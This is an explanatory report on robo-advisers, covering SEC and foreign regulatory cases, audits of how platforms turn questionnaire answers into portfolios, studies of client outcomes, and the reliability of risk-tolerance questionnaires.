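In April 2019 SoFi Wealth sold exchange-traded funds in about 20,000 client accounts and put the proceeds into two new funds sponsored by its parent company. The funds were on their second day of trading, and the clients' money made them larger and easier to trade, which helped market them. SoFi Wealth had not told clients that it preferred its parent's funds or that it had a conflict of interest, according to the SEC (2021).

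The sales also had tax consequences for many clients, which SoFi Wealth had not considered. Of the seven cases, this one comes closest to a failure to understand the client, because suitable advice can depend on tax status. But the firm had ignored a fact about its clients' finances rather than misjudged their attitude to risk.

Wahed Invest offered portfolios that complied with Islamic law, which excludes companies that make money from sources such as alcohol, gambling or interest. It told clients that it regularly rebalanced their accounts, but it had no rebalancing policy and did no rebalancing from at least September 2018 to July 2019, according to the SEC's settled order, *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022). It also advertised two funds of its own that did not exist. When it did launch a fund, it sold clients' shares and used more than $13 million of their money as the fund's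 starting capital, without first disclosing its interest in the fund. The penalty was $300,000 (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Orders Robo-Advisor to Pay $300K for Misleading Clients*, 2022).

Wahed's clients showed by choosing the service that compliance with Islamic law mattered to them. The firm hired a specialist adviser to check periodically whether its investments complied. It also promised each client an annual report of how much income to give to charity because it came from forbidden activities. But it had no written policies for keeping the portfolios compliant or for calculating those amounts. The SEC did not find that any investment broke Islamic law, but it penalised Wahed partly for having no reliable way to honour a preference the firm had correctly identified.

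Schwab's case is by far the largest. Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, and advertised that it had no hidden fees. Each portfolio held between 6% and 29.4% of the client's money in cash. In its disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and stated that the service sought "optimal" returns. Schwab's own analyses showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

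Schwab earned money from this cash by moving it to its own bank, which lent it out at a higher interest rate than it paid clients and kept the difference. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's director of enforcement, said the amount of cash was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

If the cash earned 2 percentage points a year less than the investments that could have replaced it at the same overall risk, a portfolio with 6% in cash would lose roughly 0.12 percentage points of return a year. One with 29.4% in cash would lose roughly 0.59 points, or $294 a year on a $50,000 account. That is more than twice the median robo-adviser's 0.25% fee, but account statements would not have listed it as a fee.

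The most conservative portfolios held the most cash, so the clients who most wanted safety had the largest share of their money subject to this arrangement. A questionnaire that identified cautious clients more accurately would not have helped them, because it would have placed them more reliably in the portfolios with the most cash.

Schwab paid about $52 million in repaid profits and interest and a $135 million penalty. According to the SEC's summary of the proceedings, *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the agency charged three Schwab subsidiaries, two under both the antifraud and compliance provisions and the third over advertising and compliance. The SEC objected that Schwab had presented a decision about its own revenue as the result of a method for getting clients the best return. Charles Schwab responded that cash is a key part of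 any sound investment strategy through different market cycles. That is a fair point about cautious clients, who need safe assets, but the SEC had not objected to cash as such.

Ally Invest, which later settled its own case, made a similar decision in September 2019, when it began offering a robo-adviser account with no advisory fee and 30% of every client's money in cash. For three years this was the default recommendation for new clients. The cash earned interest for an outside broker, which passed part of it to Ally's affiliated broker, and Ally's affiliated bank also received and lent out some of the deposits. Ally had set the 30% partly to make up for the missing fee, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), but it did not disclose this conflict until August 2025. It had also told clients that it managed portfolios using Markowitz's modern portfolio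 theory, although it applied the theory only to the other 70%.

A fixed cash share limits how well any questionnaire can work. With the figures used earlier for stocks (an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%), an investor with a γ below about 2.2 would want more than 70% in stocks. The default account could not hold that much, whatever the client answered. Because Ally advertised the cash as a buffer against risk, a client could easily have assumed that it reflected their own caution.

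Ally's penalty was far smaller than Schwab's payment. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* points out that the SEC neither found that Ally's investors had lost money nor ordered repayment. The law firm concludes that the SEC will pursue negligent disclosure even when it has not shown financial harm.

Other recent cases concern conflicts of interest among staff. In August 2025 the SEC sanctioned two investment advisers and an affiliated broker for failing to disclose incentives to enrol clients in fee-based programmes. Their combined payments exceeded $25 million (Seward & Kissel, 2025). In September 2026 the SEC fined Zoe Financial, which matches people with human advisers, $450,000 over an undisclosed conflict in its referrals. *SEC fines Zoe Financial $450K over undisclosed referral conflict* (Almazora, 2026) reports that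 the firm's salespeople often went beyond the matching algorithm when they recommended advisers. A human who overrides the software can therefore introduce a conflict of interest as well as correct a mistake.

### Regulators that examined risk profiling itself

Some regulators outside the United States have looked more directly at whether firms understand their customers. The most detailed early review was *Assessing suitability* (2011), from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor in the UK. The FSA examined 11 risk-profiling tools, which advisers used to turn a customer's answers into a risk category, and found weaknesses in nine that could produce flawed results. Some tools had poor questions or gave answers inappropriate weights, and in some a small change in the answers could move the customer to another category.

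The FSA also looked back at customer files in which it had judged the investment unsuitable. In half of them, the investment did not match the risk the customer was willing and able to take. This shows that a regulator can find mismatches between clients and portfolios by examining individual files. It isn't evidence about robo-advisers, because most of the advice came from people, often with the help of such tools.

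In 2018 the FCA reviewed seven firms that managed portfolios online and three that gave automated advice. Many of the online portfolio managers did not properly evaluate clients' knowledge and experience, investment objectives or capacity for loss. These were faults in how firms found out about their clients, and the US enforcement cases found no faults of that kind. The FCA gave the firms feedback and did not announce fines.

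That year, Australia's regulator reviewed a sample of advice from Plenty Wealth, an online service, and was concerned that some recommendations conflicted with clients' goals. The service stopped giving personal advice through its online tools.

*Current Practices for Risk Profiling in Canada* (Brayman et al., 2015), a review for an advisory panel of the Ontario Securities Commission, found about five in six of the questionnaires it examined unfit for purpose. Common problems included too few questions, confusing wording and arbitrary scoring. The questionnaires came mainly from conventional firms, but they have the same faults when a robo-adviser puts them online, where there is often nobody to notice that a client is confused.

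The EU's findings were milder. National regulators checked firms' suitability assessments in a joint exercise in 2020, and ESMA reported that firms' understanding of their clients was adequate overall. The shortcomings were mostly in newer requirements, such as comparing the costs of equivalent products. The exercise covered investment firms in general. "Adequate" here means that firms complied with the rules, but a firm can ask the required questions and still get unreliable answers.

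Regulators have also fined firms over risk profiling by human advisers. In 2011 the FSA fined Credit Suisse's UK private bank £5.95 million over sales of complex products, partly because the bank had inadequate controls for assessing customers' attitudes to risk. In 2014 the FCA fined Santander UK £12.4 million, partly because its advisers had not properly considered how much risk customers were prepared to take.

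### Why US penalties do not concern misread clients

The seven US cases fit the hypothesis that penalties for robo-advisers rarely concern misread risk tolerance, but seven is a small number. The SEC brought 235 standalone enforcement actions in the year to September 2026 (SEC, 2026). The absence of cases about misread risk tolerance could mean that robo-advisers judge it well, that misreadings are hard to prove, or that the SEC looks for other things.

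Good practice is the least convincing explanation. SEC examiners found questionnaires with too few data points, and the UK and Canadian reviews found serious weaknesses in risk-profiling tools. Many clients may still have ended up with reasonable portfolios, since a mix of cheap index funds is hard to get badly wrong. But firms that don't test their advice against clients' objectives can't know whether their clients did.

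Difficulty of proof explains more. In the cases that the SEC did bring, the evidence was on record. Investigators could count the wash sales at Wealthfront, and Schwab had its own analyses of the cash. There is no comparable record of a client's true risk tolerance. If a client complains that a portfolio was too risky, the firm's main defence is the questionnaire in which the client claimed to be comfortable with risk, even though that questionnaire may have caused the error.

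Harm is hard to show as well. Suppose a client who should have 40% in stocks gets 70%. In a year when stocks earn 10 percentage points more than safe assets, the mistake raises the client's return by 3 points. Robo-advisers spread during a long period of mostly rising markets, when clients with too much risk usually gained from it. Clients with too little risk missed out on returns, but they had little reason to suspect it.

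Still, the Credit Suisse and Santander cases show that a regulator can penalise poor risk profiling by focusing on the firm's process. US law allows something similar with human advisers. The SEC charged One Oak Capital Management and one of its advisers with failing to consider adequately whether moving from brokerage to advisory accounts was in clients' interest, according to GRIP's *SEC settles charges involving fiduciary duty lapses against firm, IA rep*. That case was about whether the type of account, rather than the level of risk, suited the clients.

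The SEC's enforcement priorities therefore seem to matter a good deal. Stradley Ronon found that under the current chair, Paul Atkins, all but one of the agency's fiduciary cases have rested on the duty to disclose conflicts of interest, not on the wider duty of care. The agency says it gives priority to fraud, serious harm and individual accountability, and two-thirds of its standalone actions in the latest year included charges against at least one person. A badly worded question about market crashes is unlikely to meet any of those criteria. Examiners can deal with it through a deficiency letter, which the public never sees.

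SEC examiners noticed thin questionnaires, so the agency knew about the problem. Examinations led to the Betterment case and contributed to the Schwab case, but none of these seven cases came from what examiners found about questionnaires. The SEC would not have needed to prove any client's true risk tolerance to bring a case over questionnaires. It charged Wahed with lacking written policies to keep its portfolios in line with Islamic law, without showing that any holding broke that law. It could presumably charge a robo-adviser in the same way for having no adequate procedure to find out how much risk its clients can take.

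## What robo-advisers recommend and how their clients fare

Many robo-advisers show a recommended portfolio before the client pays in any money, so outsiders can check part of what the SEC's cases left unexamined. A researcher can audit how a service turns answers into a portfolio by inventing a client, filling in the questionnaire and noting the recommendation. Economists have used the account records of banks, brokers and robo-advisers to find out how real clients fared.

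### One client, many portfolios

In an early audit in 2015, the research firm Cerulli Associates compared the portfolios that seven online tools suggested for a hypothetical 27-year-old saving for retirement. The share in stocks ranged from 51% to 90%, and the share in bonds from 10% to 40%. If stocks fell by 40% and everything else held its value, this client would lose about 20% of their savings with one tool and 36% with another. FINRA cited the comparison in its 2016 report, part of which appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FINRA's Report On Digital Investment Advice*, and warned that tools with a similar approach to investing may still produce very different results.

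A 2019 audit tested 53 platforms, 25 in the United States and 28 in Germany, using three invented clients. All three were 48-year-old men who earned €57,000 a year and were saving for retirement with a horizon of three to five years. They differed mainly in their attitude to risk.

| Invented client | Average share in stocks | Standard deviation across platforms | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
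| Conservative | 35% | 28 points | 0% | 100% |
| Moderate | 56% | 23 points | 14% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 73% | 23 points | 18% | 100% |

The averages are in the right order, so the platforms as a group responded to what clients said about risk. But at least one platform recommended all stocks for the conservative client, while another recommended only 18% stocks for the aggressive client. The client's profile explained 28% of the variation in recommended stock shares. Adding the platform's country, the number of portfolios it offered and the kinds of product it sold raised this to 58%.

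A platform's product range had a surprisingly large effect on how much it recommended investing in stocks. When stock products made up 10 percentage points more of the range, the recommended share of stocks was about 4 points higher on average, and 8 points higher for the conservative client. Other things equal, US platforms recommended about 8 points more in stocks than German ones.

Some of the disagreement may come from the invented client profiles. Few 48-year-olds saving for retirement will need the money within five years, so a platform that gave more weight to the retirement goal would recommend more stocks than one that gave more weight to the five-year horizon.

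### What disagreement proves

All seven of Cerulli's tools could have read the client accurately and still recommended different portfolios, because a recommendation also depends on the firm's market forecast. Suppose that every tool had correctly estimated the 27-year-old's γ at 2 and assumed a volatility of 18% for stocks. Under the mean-variance formula, a firm that expected stocks to earn 3.3 percentage points a year more than safe assets would recommend 51% in stocks, and a firm that expected 5.8 points would recommend 90%. Both are reasonable long-run forecasts.

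However, forecasts alone probably can't explain the 2019 results. In the formula, a more optimistic forecast multiplies every client's stock share by the same factor, so platforms that differ only in their forecasts should disagree by fewer percentage points about clients who hold less in stocks. The standard deviation for the moderate client was 41% of the average share. At the same proportion, the standard deviation for the conservative client would have been about 14 percentage points, but it was 28. The platforms probably also differed in how they interpreted caution or in which portfolios they had available, and the effect of the product range suggests that the available portfolios mattered.

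These findings don't show that a service misjudged anybody. An invented client has no attitude to risk beyond the answers on the form, so an audit can reveal that a service ignores an answer but not that the answer was misleading. Real people answer less predictably, and even the order of the options can change what experienced investors say about risk, according to *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*.

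### Questions that change nothing

Comparing answers within one service avoids the problem of forecasts, because the firm's market forecast stays the same for every client. Tertilt and Scholz did this between April and June 2016 with seven German, three British and three US services. Their program tried all possible combinations of answers, or at least a wide range, and recorded the resulting risk profile and share of stocks. They also sorted the questions into 35 groups to compare the questionnaires.

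Some services asked questions that had no effect on the client's risk category. Ross (2019) notes in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, a summary of the work for investment professionals, that this may disconcert clients and could lead them to reject the advice. The services also tended to ask fewer questions than human advisers, but the share of the portfolio they recommended holding in stocks was not significantly different.

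Scherer and Lehner (2022), in *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*, applied the method on a much larger scale. In June 2021 their scripts submitted about 243,000 combinations of answers to 16 German services, which together managed roughly three-quarters of the money in the German market. For each service they built a statistical model that predicted the share in risky assets (everything except bonds and cash) from the answers. To measure how important a question was, they shuffled its answers at random among the invented clients and checked how much worse the model's predictions became.

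Questions about risk aversion affected recommendations most at 12 of the 16 services, questions about investment experience at three, and questions about the client's goal at one. Services generally recommended more stocks for longer horizons. Every service asked how much the client wanted to invest, but wealth and income hardly affected the recommendations. The table shows six of the services.

| Service | Portfolios on offer | Share in risky assets, lowest to highest | Most influential answer | Variation explained by that answer |
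|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidvest | 3 | 25–75% | Risk aversion | 100% |
| Growney | 4 | 30–100% | Risk aversion | 35% |
| Navigator | 6 | 22–63% | Experience | 29% |
| Ginmon | 10 | 8–92% | Risk aversion | 100% |
| Zeedin | 19 | 19–82% | Goal | 77% |
| Scalable Capital | 76 | 9–79% | Risk aversion | 89% |

Some disagreement between the services is unavoidable because they offer different ranges of portfolios. Navigator would put 63% of the most risk-tolerant client's money in risky assets and Growney would put in 100%, however well each service understood the client. Twelve of the 16 services offered ten portfolios or fewer. At Ginmon, 43,200 combinations of answers led to ten portfolios, with 4,320 combinations for each.

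A firm may need an answer for its legal records even if it doesn't use it to choose a portfolio. But some of the ignored answers concern risk capacity, which is a more serious problem. At Ginmon, Solidvest and Whitebox, risk aversion alone determined the portfolio. Fifteen of the 16 services asked about the client's time horizon, so at least two of these three must have asked but ignored the answer when setting the share in risky assets. Such a service could give FINRA's retirement saver and graduate student the same portfolio if they felt the same about risk.

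The prominence of experience is also odd, because finance theory gives no clear reason why a novice should hold fewer stocks than an expert with the same wealth and preferences. Scherer and Lehner attribute the practice to the EU's suitability rules and to ESMA's guidance that firms should be alert to inexperienced clients who want a lot of risk.

They also criticise the services because none collected the information needed to account for a client's future salary. A young government employee might have 90% of their total wealth in the form of future salary, which is about as safe as a government bond. Even if this client disliked risk, an investment account entirely in stocks could make sense, because stocks would be only a tenth of their total wealth. One service asked about the client's profession, but the answer had no significant effect.

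Scherer and Lehner think the firms know the theory but ignore it for commercial reasons. Clients trust advice that matches their existing beliefs, and a firm would struggle to defend the employee's portfolio in court after a crash. This interpretation is plausible, but the scripts could not measure the firms' motives. Ignoring the theory may also be wiser than they suggest, because a salary is like a bond only for someone who keeps the job.

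### How human advisers compare

A human adviser can learn things about a client that no short form would reveal. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) examines whether this knowledge affects portfolios, using records from Canadian firms that sell mutual funds through advisers. The main sample had 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients between 1999 and 2012. The records included the clients' answers about risk tolerance, horizon, income, wealth and financial knowledge.

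The advisers took risk tolerance into account. Clients in the highest category held nearly 40 percentage points more of their portfolios in stocks than those in the lowest, after allowing for other traits. But client traits together explained only 13% of the variation in the share held in stocks. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile for stock share to one at the 75th raised a client's share by 20 percentage points, about as much as moving from "low to moderate" risk tolerance to "high".

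Foerster and colleagues tested whether clients who like risk simply choose advisers who do too. They studied clients who had changed advisers, which let them hold each client's lasting characteristics constant. The adviser's identity still mattered, raising the explained variation from 30% to 45%. By far the best predictor of a client's stock share was how much the adviser held in stocks in their own account. The advisers seem to have assumed that clients shared their preferences and beliefs.

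The 2019 audit of 53 platforms is a closer match for this 13% than the German audit, because it compares clients across many providers. The client's profile explained 28% of the variation in the 2019 audit, though this partly reflects the researchers' choice of three very different clients. In the German audit, client answers explained 82% on average, but that figure is for one service at a time, and software gives the same portfolio to everyone who gives the same answers. Real accounts also vary because of past purchases, market movements and clients who reject advice.

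The portfolio that a client of a Canadian fund dealer got depended heavily on which adviser they happened to see. Automation removes the differences between advisers within a firm, but a robo-adviser client's portfolio still depends on which firm's website they chose.

Canadian advice was also expensive. The average client paid nearly 2.7% of their assets a year in fees, about 1.7 percentage points more than for a lifecycle fund, which automatically shifts from stocks to bonds as retirement approaches.

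Clients did get more exposure to stocks for their fees. In the early 2000s, new registration rules for fund dealers made advisers scarcer everywhere in Canada except Quebec, where the rules didn't apply. Foerster and colleagues compared households inside and outside Quebec and estimated that having an adviser raised the share in stocks by 30 percentage points among the households affected. If stocks earn 6 points a year more than safe assets, that adds 1.8 points a year to expected return, and the extra fees took nearly all of it.

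### What happens to people who adopt a robo-adviser

Most studies of people who adopt automated advice compare them with people who manage their own money, not with clients of human advisers.

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a tool that an Indian brokerage offered to its clients. The software used Markowitz's method to suggest a better mix of shares, and the client could carry out all the trades with one click. Clients who had held only a few stocks ended up with more stocks, less volatility and better returns. Those who already held more than ten stocks traded more and paid more in fees, but their average returns did not improve. Common mistakes, such as selling shares that had risen too readily while holding on to those that had fallen, became less frequent in both groups but did not disappear.

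Keen investors may adopt such a tool just as they are changing their habits anyway, so D'Acunto and colleagues used a campaign in which the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients whom staff tried to reach on the same day but who didn't pick up. This comparison gave similar results. It is better than a simple before-and-after test but not as good as a randomised trial, because people who answer the phone and agree to try the tool may differ from those who don't answer.

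Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, examined a service closer to a typical US robo-adviser. Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services combines an algorithm with access to human advisers. It assigns each client to one of five paths, which set how the portfolio's risk changes over time, according to the client's risk tolerance and horizon. The sample consisted of more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments at Vanguard and joined the service between 2015 and 2017. (Utkus worked for Vanguard until 2020.)

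Index funds rose from 46% to 81% of clients' wealth and international funds from 11% to 31%, while cash fell from 19% to 2%. Total risk fell by 15.8% and expected returns fell only slightly, so the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the safe rate divided by volatility, rose by 16.1%. The clients who gained most had owned few stocks, few index funds or few foreign investments.

The benefit to clients is less clear for costs. The annual charges on their funds fell from 0.23% to 0.10%, but most clients also paid an advisory fee of 0.30%, which brought the total to 0.40%. For a client with the median $407,652, the total rose by about $690 a year. Rossi and Utkus estimate that the service also saved each client six hours a year, worth roughly $450.

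A higher Sharpe ratio is good evidence of better diversification, but it doesn't show whether the service chose the right amount of risk. Moving half of a portfolio into a safe asset halves both the excess return and the volatility, so the ratio stays the same. A cautious client and a bold client can therefore have the same Sharpe ratio, and swapping their portfolios would not change it.

The amount of risk some clients took changed a lot. Before they joined, the middle 80% of clients held between 25% and 100% of their portfolios in stocks, and afterwards between 40% and 85%. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), an earlier draft, reports that clients who started with about 5% in stocks moved to nearly 50%, and those who started with about 95% moved to roughly 70%.

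These moves might have corrected mistakes or overridden real preferences. Suppose a client goes from 5% in stocks to 50%. If they had simply left their savings in cash and would be happiest with 50%, the mean-variance formula makes the change worth about 1 percentage point of return a year (with an expected excess return of 5%, as before). If they really wanted 5%, the change costs them about 10 points a year. Age accounts for some of the movement, since the service tended to give younger clients more stocks and older clients fewer. Clients also had to accept the plan before it took effect. But the account data can't show how many of them got the level of risk that suited them.

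Neither the Indian tool nor the Vanguard service was aimed at people with little money. *Robo advisors and access to wealth management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) studies what happened when Wealthfront became accessible to less wealthy people by cutting its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500 in 2015. The share of new clients from the second and third fifths of the US wealth distribution roughly doubled, but there was no change among the poorest fifth.

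Reher and Sokolinski then used a model of lifetime saving to estimate that the new clients' benefit was worth 0.8% of lifetime consumption on average. The figure was 1.7% for people over 55 and 0.6% for people under 35, many of whom would soon have saved enough to meet the old minimum anyway. These are estimates of how much Wealthfront's portfolios should help clients, not measurements of how much they did.

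Most of the estimated benefit came from how the portfolios were built. Without the better diversification, the benefit would have been 70% smaller, and removing the extra exposure to bonds would have reduced it by as much. Differences in exposure to the stock market as a whole had almost no effect. Some personalisation did help, because Wealthfront gave more stocks to younger and wealthier clients. But a form can collect age and wealth fairly easily, unlike a client's feelings about a market crash.

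*Automated Financial Management* (Reher and Sun, 2019) compared automated portfolios with matched traditional ones and found that poorly diversified investors were also more likely to open an automated account. Robo-advisers' clients therefore include many people with the most to gain from basic diversification. Someone who already owns a cheap, broad index fund shouldn't expect the same benefit.

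### Overrides and selling in a crash

Overrides could show how often real clients think a service has misjudged them, but the evidence is limited. After joining, Vanguard's clients could ask an adviser to change their portfolios. Rossi and Utkus had no data on these requests but report that, anecdotally, they were uncommon.

Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret. According to Rossi and Utkus, a human adviser explained each plan before the client joined and could adjust it within set limits, so clients who disagreed with the algorithm could have resolved this with the adviser before the account data began. Others may have left their portfolios alone because they were satisfied or never thought about them.

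Some robo-advisers leave each decision to the client. Brière and Bianchi (2022), in *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice*, studied one that proposes investments and rebalancing for employee savings plans. The firm has a record of which proposals savers accept or reject, so it should learn more about their wishes than a firm that trades automatically. But savers who ignore the proposals don't get the benefit of rebalancing.

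Whether clients sell during a market fall would be a tougher test of a risk profile, because a client who sells at the bottom probably had more risk than they could tolerate. The Vanguard data can't provide much of a test, because stock market volatility averaged only about 12% a year between 2015 and 2017, well below the 18% assumed in the examples above, and there was no crash on the scale of 2008. The involvement of human advisers also made clients less likely to quit. If few clients leave such a service in a crisis, the reason may be that an adviser reassured them, not that the questionnaire measured their risk tolerance well.

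The firms could compare how clients with different risk profiles behaved in the market declines of 2020 and 2022, using the kind of account records that SEC examiners requested in 2017. They would need to account for the larger losses that aggressive clients suffered.

### When a rough profile is good enough

The best defence of robo-advisers is that clients can benefit from them even when the questionnaire is fairly inaccurate. Suppose a client's ideal share in stocks is 50%, but the service chooses 70%. Under the same assumptions as before, the error costs the client about 0.2 percentage points of return a year. Canadian clients paid 1.7 points more for human advice than for a lifecycle fund, more than eight times the cost of the error. The gap is smaller in the United States, where the typical traditional adviser charges 0.75 points more than the typical robo-adviser, but it still exceeds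 the cost of the error.

Poor diversification can be expensive too. Suppose the same client instead picks a handful of shares with the same expected return as the whole market but a volatility of 30%. Even if the client cuts stocks to 18% of the portfolio to allow for the extra risk, they are about 0.8 points a year worse off than with the ideal diversified portfolio.

The account studies support this defence best for people who would otherwise hold a few shares or too much cash, including people of modest wealth who couldn't meet a traditional adviser's minimum. That support doesn't extend to investors who were already well diversified. The case against human advisers is more indirect, because none of these studies compared similar people assigned to either robo-advice or human advice. It combines the Canadian evidence on fees and habits with what robo-advisers charge. Human advisers may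 also help with taxes, debts and retirement plans, which comparisons of portfolios leave out.

The defence is also much weaker for very cautious clients, for whom low fees and good diversification may not make up for the wrong risk profile. If the ideal share is 20% and the service chooses 70%, the cost rises to about 3.1 points a year, more than the entire annual fee that the average Canadian client paid. Mistakes this large are quite possible, given that the 53 platforms disagreed most about the conservative client.

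## How reliably questionnaires measure risk tolerance

A real client, unlike an invented one, might be rated "moderate" one month and "moderate growth" the next, with no change in circumstances. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated or across its items. Validity is how well it measures what it was designed to measure. Most research on both covers only willingness to take risk, which psychologists usually call risk tolerance or risk preference. Capacity to take risk is less of a problem, because facts such as the date of a tuition bill don't change with the client's mood.

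### Agreement between the questions

The cheapest check needs only one sitting. If all the questions measure the same attitude, people who give a bold answer to one should tend to give bold answers to the others. Psychologists call this internal consistency and usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha:

α = (N × c) / (v + (N − 1) × c)

Here N is the number of questions, v is the average variance of the answers to a single question, and c is the average covariance between two questions, which measures how strongly their answers move together. If the questions have nothing in common, c and α are both 0. If they all give the same information, c equals v and α is 1.

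Suppose v is 1 and c is 0.2, a fairly weak link between any two questions. Five such questions have an α of 0.56, ten have 0.71 and 25 have 0.86. α rises even though the added questions are no better, because errors in single answers partly cancel when the service adds up the answers.

In *Financial Risk Tolerance*, a review for investment professionals, Grable (2017) recommends a reliability of at least 0.70 and treats 0.90 or more as excellent. The review cites a calculation that a 15-question scale with a reliability of 0.71 would need ten more questions to reach 0.80. By the same formula, cutting that scale to five questions, the number of risk questions in the Schwab quiz, would lower its reliability to about 0.45. The Schwab quiz itself could be more or less reliable than that, depending on its questions.

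A high α doesn't make a questionnaire valid. Answers to five questions about when a client needs the money would be highly consistent but reveal nothing about the client's willingness to take risks. Grable finds such questions mixed into typical advisers' forms. The best of the five sample questions in the review is about what the client would do after a crash, but Grable notes little evidence that people can predict their own actions well.

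Alpha also does not detect anything that affects all the answers in a sitting. If a client has just read about a market crash and answers every question more cautiously than usual, the answers are still consistent with each other.

### What measurement error does to a client

Classical test theory treats each score as a true score plus a random error. The true score is the average that a person would get over many repetitions, if they could forget their earlier answers each time. The typical size of the error is the standard error of measurement:

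standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

A questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 might have a standard deviation of 15 points across clients and a reliability of 0.75, which is above Grable's minimum. Its standard error would be 15 × √0.25, or 7.5 points. If a client's true score is 55 and the next risk profile starts at 60, an overestimate of more than 5 points, or two-thirds of a standard error, puts the client in the riskier profile. If errors follow a normal distribution, this happens about 25% of the time.

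The table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities. The last column assumes five equal profiles, each 20 points wide, and a client in the exact middle of one of the three inner ones. (Clients in the lowest and highest profiles have only one boundary to cross, so those near the ends of the scale are safer.)

| Reliability | Standard error | Client 5 points below a boundary lands above it | Client in the middle of a profile lands outside it |
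|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.7 points | 15% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 7.5 points | 25% | 18% |
| 0.45 | 11.1 points | 33% | 37% |

With eight profiles instead of five, the 18% rises to about 40%. The questionnaire may be unable to distinguish neighbouring profiles, even though having more of them looks more personal.

Most of these errors cost clients little. Suppose a client belongs in the middle of Schwab's "moderate" profile, with 46% in stocks, but the questionnaire puts them in the middle of "moderate growth", with 62%. Under the mean-variance assumptions used earlier, the mistake costs about 0.14 percentage points of return a year. A mistake of two profiles costs about 0.5 points. Random error in a decent questionnaire therefore threatens clients less than a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing.

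Measurement error does more harm when a firm repeatedly acts on it. Grable describes an adviser who tests a client every year and gets scores of 75, 71, 82, 69 and 75. The test has a reliability of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 10, so its standard error is about 6 points, and a client whose attitude to risk never changed could easily produce those scores. The duty to keep client information current makes sense for facts, but a firm that changed this client's portfolio after every test would mostly be reacting to measurement error, and it would do better to average the scores.

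Extreme scores are more likely than average ones to contain a large error that pushes them away from the average. If the average client scores 50 and reliability is 0.75, the best estimate for someone who scores 80 is 72.5. A service that doesn't adjust for this will tend to give the highest-scoring clients too much risk and the lowest-scoring clients too little.

### Clients who answer inconsistently

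These formulas assume that everyone's answers contain the same amount of error, but some clients answer much more erratically than others. *Trusting Clients' Financial Risk Tolerance Survey Scores (Summary)* (2019), from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, describes research by Hartnett, Gerrans and Faff into how to identify these clients. The researchers studied 3,110 clients of advisory firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand who had completed a 25-question survey at least twice between 2001 and 2009. They put each client's answers on a common scale and calculated the standard deviation of those answers.

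Clients whose answers varied more within one survey also had less stable total scores from one survey to the next. The most inconsistent fifth stood out from everyone else, and changes in their age, income or other circumstances did not readily explain the instability. Hartnett and colleagues recommend having this fifth retake the survey. People's answers were generally more consistent the second time, which suggests they learn from taking it.

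A service could run this check without asking any new questions. In the earlier example, both parents scored 22 on the Schwab quiz, but the standard deviation of their five answers about risk was 1.0 points for the first parent and 2.7 for the second. (This crude version of the check doesn't convert the answers to a common scale.) The larger spread reflects a conflict among the second parent's answers that can't be seen in the total. But the spread of only five answers is a rough measure, and the evidence for the method comes from a survey five times as long.

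Averaging a client's scores from two sittings of the questionnaire helps even when the second set of answers is no more accurate than the first. If the errors in the two sittings are independent, the client 5 points below the boundary has a 17% chance of landing in the riskier profile, down from 25% with one sitting.

### Asking later, and asking another way

A retest correlation compares people's scores on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. Researchers also use correlations to check whether two methods give similar results for the same people.

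*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports an unusually large study, in which 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin took a full day of tests. The tests produced 39 measures. Twenty-two came from questionnaires about attitudes to risk, and eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, mostly for real money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon. Six months later, 109 of the participants took the tests again.

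The tasks did worse than the questionnaires, although many economists trust them more because calling oneself bold on a form has no consequences. The tasks' average retest correlation was 0.46, against 0.68 for the attitude questionnaires. The tasks also hardly correlated with each other (0.08 on average) or with the questionnaires (0.06). When the researchers ranked people by their average position across the nine behavioural measures, the result looked much like a random ranking. The attitude measures had an average correlation of 0.20 with each other, which is low, but they cover attitudes as different as those to investing and dangerous sports.

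One possible explanation is that simple scores, such as the number of risky choices, are too crude. Pedroni and colleagues tested this in *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017) by fitting models of decision-making to the same participants' choices. The models' estimates of each person's preferences were still inconsistent across tasks. According to the University of Basel, where several of the researchers worked, people used different strategies in different tasks, with little pattern to the differences. Behaviour also depended on features such as whether a task looked like a game or presented risk more abstractly, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk Preference is a Relatively Stable Personality Trait* (2017).

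This is awkward for finance theory, in which choices between gambles are the natural way to estimate γ. One tool in FINRA's review asked users to pick mixes of two securities. This method is closer to the theory than an ordinary scored quiz, but it may not measure clients' risk tolerance more accurately.

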